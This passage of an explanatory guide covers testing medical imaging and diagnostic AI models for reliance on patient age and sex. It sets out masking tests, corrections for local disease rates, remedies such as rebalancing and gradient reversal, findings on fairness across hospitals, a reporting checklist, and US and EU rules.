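| Drop | Drop | Unstable | The model learned disease rates that don't hold elsewhere | Correct the scores for local rates in each group; retrain if that fails |
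| Drop | No drop | Stable | The model needs age or sex to interpret another input, or can't handle the blank | Repeat the test with realistic values; keep the input if the loss remains |
| Drop | No drop | Unstable | The other input may mean something different elsewhere | Compare how the hospitals measure and record it |
| No drop | Drop | Stable | The model infers age or sex from other inputs, and the link holds elsewhere | Keep the model, but report the reliance |
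| No drop | Drop | Unstable | The model infers age or sex, and the link fails elsewhere | Correct the scores in each group; if that fails, change the training and repeat every test |
| No drop | No drop | Stable | Age and sex add little to performance | Use the model and keep monitoring it |
| No drop | No drop | Unstable | The cause is probably something other than age or sex | Look for differences in scanners, departments or diagnostic standards |

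If the AUROC falls both after masking and among patients of the same age, the lower figure shows roughly how well the model would do without help from age. Before buying the full model, a hospital should compare it with the demographics-only baseline. If the model is barely better, a formula using age and sex may serve almost as well.

If performance drops after masking age but not among patients of the same age, the drop may be harmless, as it was for the model that needed age to interpret blood pressure. To rule out the possibility that the blank input itself caused the drop, testers can enter a realistic age for everyone and check whether the drop remains.

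Results are most likely to mislead when performance does not drop after masking but drops clearly among patients of the same age, because a team that ran only the masking test would have declared the model sound. Even if such a model is stable elsewhere, its users need to know that the score already reflects age, or they may count age twice.

If neither test finds a drop in performance, the model has passed only for age and sex. The hip fracture model passed for those two traits but failed when the team also matched other patient traits and hospital variables.

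When hiding an input raises performance by more than the margin, the developer should train a version without that input and check that the improvement holds on new patients.

### Correcting the scores for local disease rates

The cheapest remedy leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its probabilities. If the new hospital differs from the old one only in how common the disease is, the correction is:

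Corrected odds = model's odds × (local base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

The model from the invented hospital learned that 30% of older and 5% of younger patients were ill, but the clinic that bought it had a rate of 10% in both groups. The model gives an older patient with a faint shadow a risk of 56%, or odds of 1.29. The clinic multiplies these odds by 0.26, which is its own odds of illness (10:90) divided by the hospital's odds for older patients (30:70), and gets a risk of 25%. For a younger patient with the same shadow, the model gives 14% and the multiplier is 2.11, which also produces 25%, the true risk for both patients.

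This corrects the model's mistaken use of age only if the clinic adjusts each age group separately, which requires knowing each patient's age. A single correction based on the overall rates, 17.5% at the hospital and 10% at the clinic, would multiply everyone's odds by 0.52. An older patient with a faint shadow would still get 40.2%, and a younger patient with a dense one would get 20%. At the 40% cut-off, the clinic would call back the same people as before.

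The formula assumes that the disease looks the same in both places and that the model's probabilities were accurate where it was trained. It also requires reliable local rates. To estimate a rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, a clinic needs confirmed diagnoses for roughly 380 patients in each group. This kind of correction can't fix a model that barely separates ill from healthy patients of the same age.

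### Changing the inputs or the training

Removing age and sex from a model means training a new one without them. Masking them in the finished model is a poor substitute, as it was for race in the equation that estimates kidney function.

Removing age from the inputs lowers accuracy where age is a real risk factor. The new model may also infer age from the scan instead, which makes its reliance on age harder to detect and correct. Removing age makes more sense when the other inputs reveal little about it, or for groups for whom the model performs worse when it receives age.

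Rebalancing changes the training data so that age no longer predicts the disease. Suppose the invented hospital has 1,000 older patients, 300 of them ill, and 1,000 younger patients, 50 of them ill. Bringing both groups to 5% ill would mean discarding 263 ill older patients, three-quarters of all the cases. Discarding 833 healthy younger patients instead would bring both groups to 30% and keep every case. But the new model will overestimate the risk wherever the disease is less common than in the training data, so its scores will need correcting for local rates.

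Developers can also penalise the network during training for encoding age or sex, so that its features carry less information about them. One way is gradient reversal, which Brown and colleagues used in shortcut testing. Like erasure, the penalty may also remove signs of the disease.

Image augmentation trains the network on distorted copies of the images. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang and colleagues rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect. This reduced the difference in error rate between age groups by about 14% and between the sexes by about 22%. For Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, the reductions were 53% and 31%, though the test set had only 243 scans. These reductions are relative, so a 14% reduction would shrink a 10-point gap to 8.6 points.

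Augmentation doesn't require developers to know anyone's age or sex, and a hospital can try a version of it on a finished model. For that version, Wang and colleagues made twelve distorted copies of each test image and averaged the model's scores. But strong distortion may hide useful information, such as which way is down in a chest X-ray that shows fluid, so testers should check each diagnosis separately.

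### Do the remedies work at other hospitals?

A remedy that works on the developer's own data may not work elsewhere. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yuzhe Yang and others, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) tested this with 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The networks covered every combination of four labels, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods and twelve settings, with three repeats of each.

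The six methods were:

- ordinary training
- ReSample, which evens out how often the network sees each group
- GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the worst results
- DANN, which uses gradient reversal to remove information about the group
- CDANN, which does the same separately among ill and healthy patients
- averaging the network's weights over the course of training, a general way to make networks work better on new data

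The team defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in how often the network missed disease. For the label "No Finding", a miss means calling an ill patient healthy. For age, they compared patients aged 80 to 100 with those aged 18 to 40. With ordinary training, the gaps between these age groups reached 30 percentage points.

Networks whose features revealed more about age tended to have larger fairness gaps between age groups. The correlation was 0.82 for "No Finding" and 0.81 for an enlarged heart. For sex and pneumothorax, it was 0.59. The published *p*-value implies that the 0.82 was calculated from about 30 networks, not 3,456, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.91. The association is strong even at the lower end. But the networks differed in their training settings, and a setting that makes a network learn more of everything could increase both its encoding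 of age and its fairness gap.

The remedies worked well on new patients from the same hospital. For an enlarged heart, ordinary networks had an age gap of about 20 points, and some networks trained with GroupDRO or DANN closed it while keeping a similar AUROC. For "No Finding", however, networks with smaller age gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between age groups (a correlation of −0.85). They also had lower average precision. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when groups have different disease rates.

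The team then tested the networks on five other collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high one elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the correlation was positive but weak. For age and fluid around the lungs, however, the correlation was 0.98.

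One network trained on the California collection wrongly gave the "No Finding" label to ill men and ill women about equally often when tested on patients from that collection. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points that the California results would not have revealed.

The team took networks with a satisfactory AUROC in Boston and compared eight ways of picking one, across 42 combinations of outside collection, label and attribute. The most useful finding for developers is that picking the network that encoded the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller gaps in the outside collections than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, DANN had the smallest average gaps in those collections.

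The *p*-values for these comparisons, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, overstate the certainty. No rank test on 42 settings can produce a value that small, so the test must have treated the 1,000 bootstrap resamples as independent data. The team also chose a new threshold for each collection, and a hospital that keeps the developer's threshold could see different gaps.

Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, told Trafton of MIT News that hospitals should evaluate outside models on their own patients and train models on their own data whenever they have enough. This advice is sound even if the finding about encoding proves less general than it looked in 2024.

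### Two later tests

Two 2025 studies tried to remove demographic information from medical features and got different results. In *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development*, Tohyama, Han and colleagues (2025) used 7,169 heart ultrasound examinations from the same Boston hospital. Their network condensed the videos from each examination into 512 numbers, from which simple models predicted 21 heart conditions and measurements. During training, they applied gradient reversal at several strengths to make sex and race harder to predict.

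The weakest setting had no significant effect on how well the features revealed sex or race. Stronger settings somewhat reduced the information about sex but had no clear effect on the information about race, and they made the diagnoses much worse. The differences in performance between racial groups also remained. The team did not try to remove age, the attribute that produced the largest gaps in the X-ray study.

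Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, had more success with CT scans from a lung cancer screening trial. An existing network had converted each scan into 1,408 numbers, and the team trained a second network to rewrite those numbers without age or sex. A probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.999 to 0.669, and its average error for age rose from 2.7 to 4.2 years. Accuracy at predicting cancer within a year stayed at 0.986. Accuracy is a poor measure here because few people develop lung cancer in any one year, so a model that called everyone healthy would also score highly. However, the AUROC for predicting cancer rose slightly.

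Zheng and colleagues also falsified the cancer labels of one sex in the training data. With the original features, falsifying the men's labels eventually produced a difference of almost 1, the maximum, between the sexes' detection rates. With the rewritten features, the difference never exceeded 0.046. This fits the earlier simulation by Jones and Glocker, in which a model needed to recognise a group before it could learn to underdiagnose it. However, a model that missed nearly every cancer in both sexes would also have a small difference, so the difference is informative only alongside the detection rates.

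Their probes were linear, so more complicated traces of age and sex may remain. Neither team tested its features at another hospital, so these studies neither directly support nor directly challenge the 2024 finding that models with less demographic encoding stay fairer elsewhere.

### What a report of a masking test should contain

A reviewer can check a paper or a vendor's report against this list:

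1. **The claim.** The report states whether the test concerns the stated age and sex or any use of age and sex, and what role the developers expected them to play.
2. **The inputs.** It lists every place where age or sex enters the model, including captions, free text and values that laboratories calculate from them, such as kidney function.
3. **The replacement.** It gives the exact value or text that replaced age and sex, how often the training data contained it, and whether any software filled in the gap.
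4. **The model.** It makes clear whether the team tested the finished model or trained a new one. For new models, it gives the number of training runs and how much their results varied.
5. **The patients.** It gives the numbers of ill and healthy people, their ages and sexes, and the number of scans or records per person.
6. **The change.** It reports AUROC, missed cases, false alarms and calibration before and after masking, with the threshold fixed beforehand.
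7. **The uncertainty.** It gives a confidence interval for each change, calculated by resampling patients, and the equivalence margin that the team chose in advance.
8. **Groups and individuals.** It repeats the main results for each age and sex group and counts the patients whose diagnosis changed.
9. **The baseline.** It shows how well age and sex alone predict the disease in the same patients.
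10. **Patients of the same age and sex.** It reports the model's AUROC among them, or on a matched test set alongside a random set of the same size.
11. **A positive control.** It shows that the same test detects reliance in a model that the team deliberately trained to use age or sex.
12. **Outside hospitals.** It reports results from at least one, with the local disease rates by age and sex.

Few teams will manage all twelve items. Items 3, 7, 9 and 10 matter most, because without them a reader can't tell whether a small drop means that the model doesn't rely on the masked input, that the test was too small to detect reliance, or that the model infers age from the scan.

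The conclusion should also claim only what the test supports. For the invented model that infers age from the scan, a good conclusion would be: "Replacing the stated age with the average did not change the AUROC. Among patients of the same age, the AUROC was 0.745, compared with 0.830 overall, so part of the model's performance comes from age differences that the masking test did not remove." It would be wrong to conclude that the model does not rely on age.

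Reporting guidelines cover only some of this. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies of prediction models, has items on known health inequalities between groups, steps taken to make the model fair, and performance in key groups with confidence intervals. STARD-AI, published in 2025 for studies of diagnostic accuracy, has items on bias and fairness. Neither includes a masking test or any other test of reliance. For example, Tohyama and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and tested for shortcuts only by predicting sex and race from the features, which measures encoding rather than reliance.

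### What the law requires

None of the main American and European rules requires a test of whether a diagnostic model relies on age or sex. The closest is an American regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, which applies to hospitals and other health programs that receive federal money. It forbids them to discriminate by age, sex and several other traits through "patient care decision support tools". They must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with input variables that measure those traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

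These duties took full effect in May 2025 and still apply. A federal court struck down parts of the wider anti-discrimination rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The health department confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force.

The duty to identify tools covers those with inputs that measure age or sex. On a plain reading, it doesn't cover an X-ray model that has no age field but infers age from the bones, and a masking test wouldn't detect that inference either. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the hospital using that model.

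*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, suggests but does not require that staff check whether a tool's output varies with the age or sex it receives, a test called a counterfactual swap. The office expects more from large hospitals than from small practices. It also considers age more likely than race to have a sound clinical purpose, so a tool that uses age may need less mitigation.

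Another 2026 rule stopped HHS from using unequal effects alone to establish discrimination under Title VI, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Title VI covers race, colour and national origin, so the change doesn't directly affect age or sex.

Hospitals are losing a source of information about their tools. ONC (2024), the federal office that oversees health-record software, revised its certification requirements for decision support in a rule known as HTI-1. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 developers had to give users of certified software 31 facts about each predictive tool, such as its intended patients, training data, validation and known risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) adds that these "model cards" also covered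 the tool's inputs. The cards helped hospitals find out which tools use age or sex, though they did not require developers to test whether a tool relies on them.

ONC repealed the model cards in October 2026 in a further rule, HTI-5. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. But ONC kept the repeal of the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Under the text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most changes take effect 60 days after publication, at the end of December 2026, and the rest on January 1, 2027. A hospital that can't get a list of inputs from its vendor can still ask for one in the purchase contract, or test the model by swapping the values in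 any age and sex fields it can edit.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many diagnostic models as medical devices. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* notes that, as of mid-2024, the agency did not require developers to test these models on data from external hospitals. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommended reporting performance by characteristics such as age and sex. FDA guidance is not binding, so it doesn't require developers to test whether their models rely on age and sex.

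In the European Union, the AI Act classifies AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It doesn't prescribe a specific method, such as a masking test. As of late 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as their start date, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone it.
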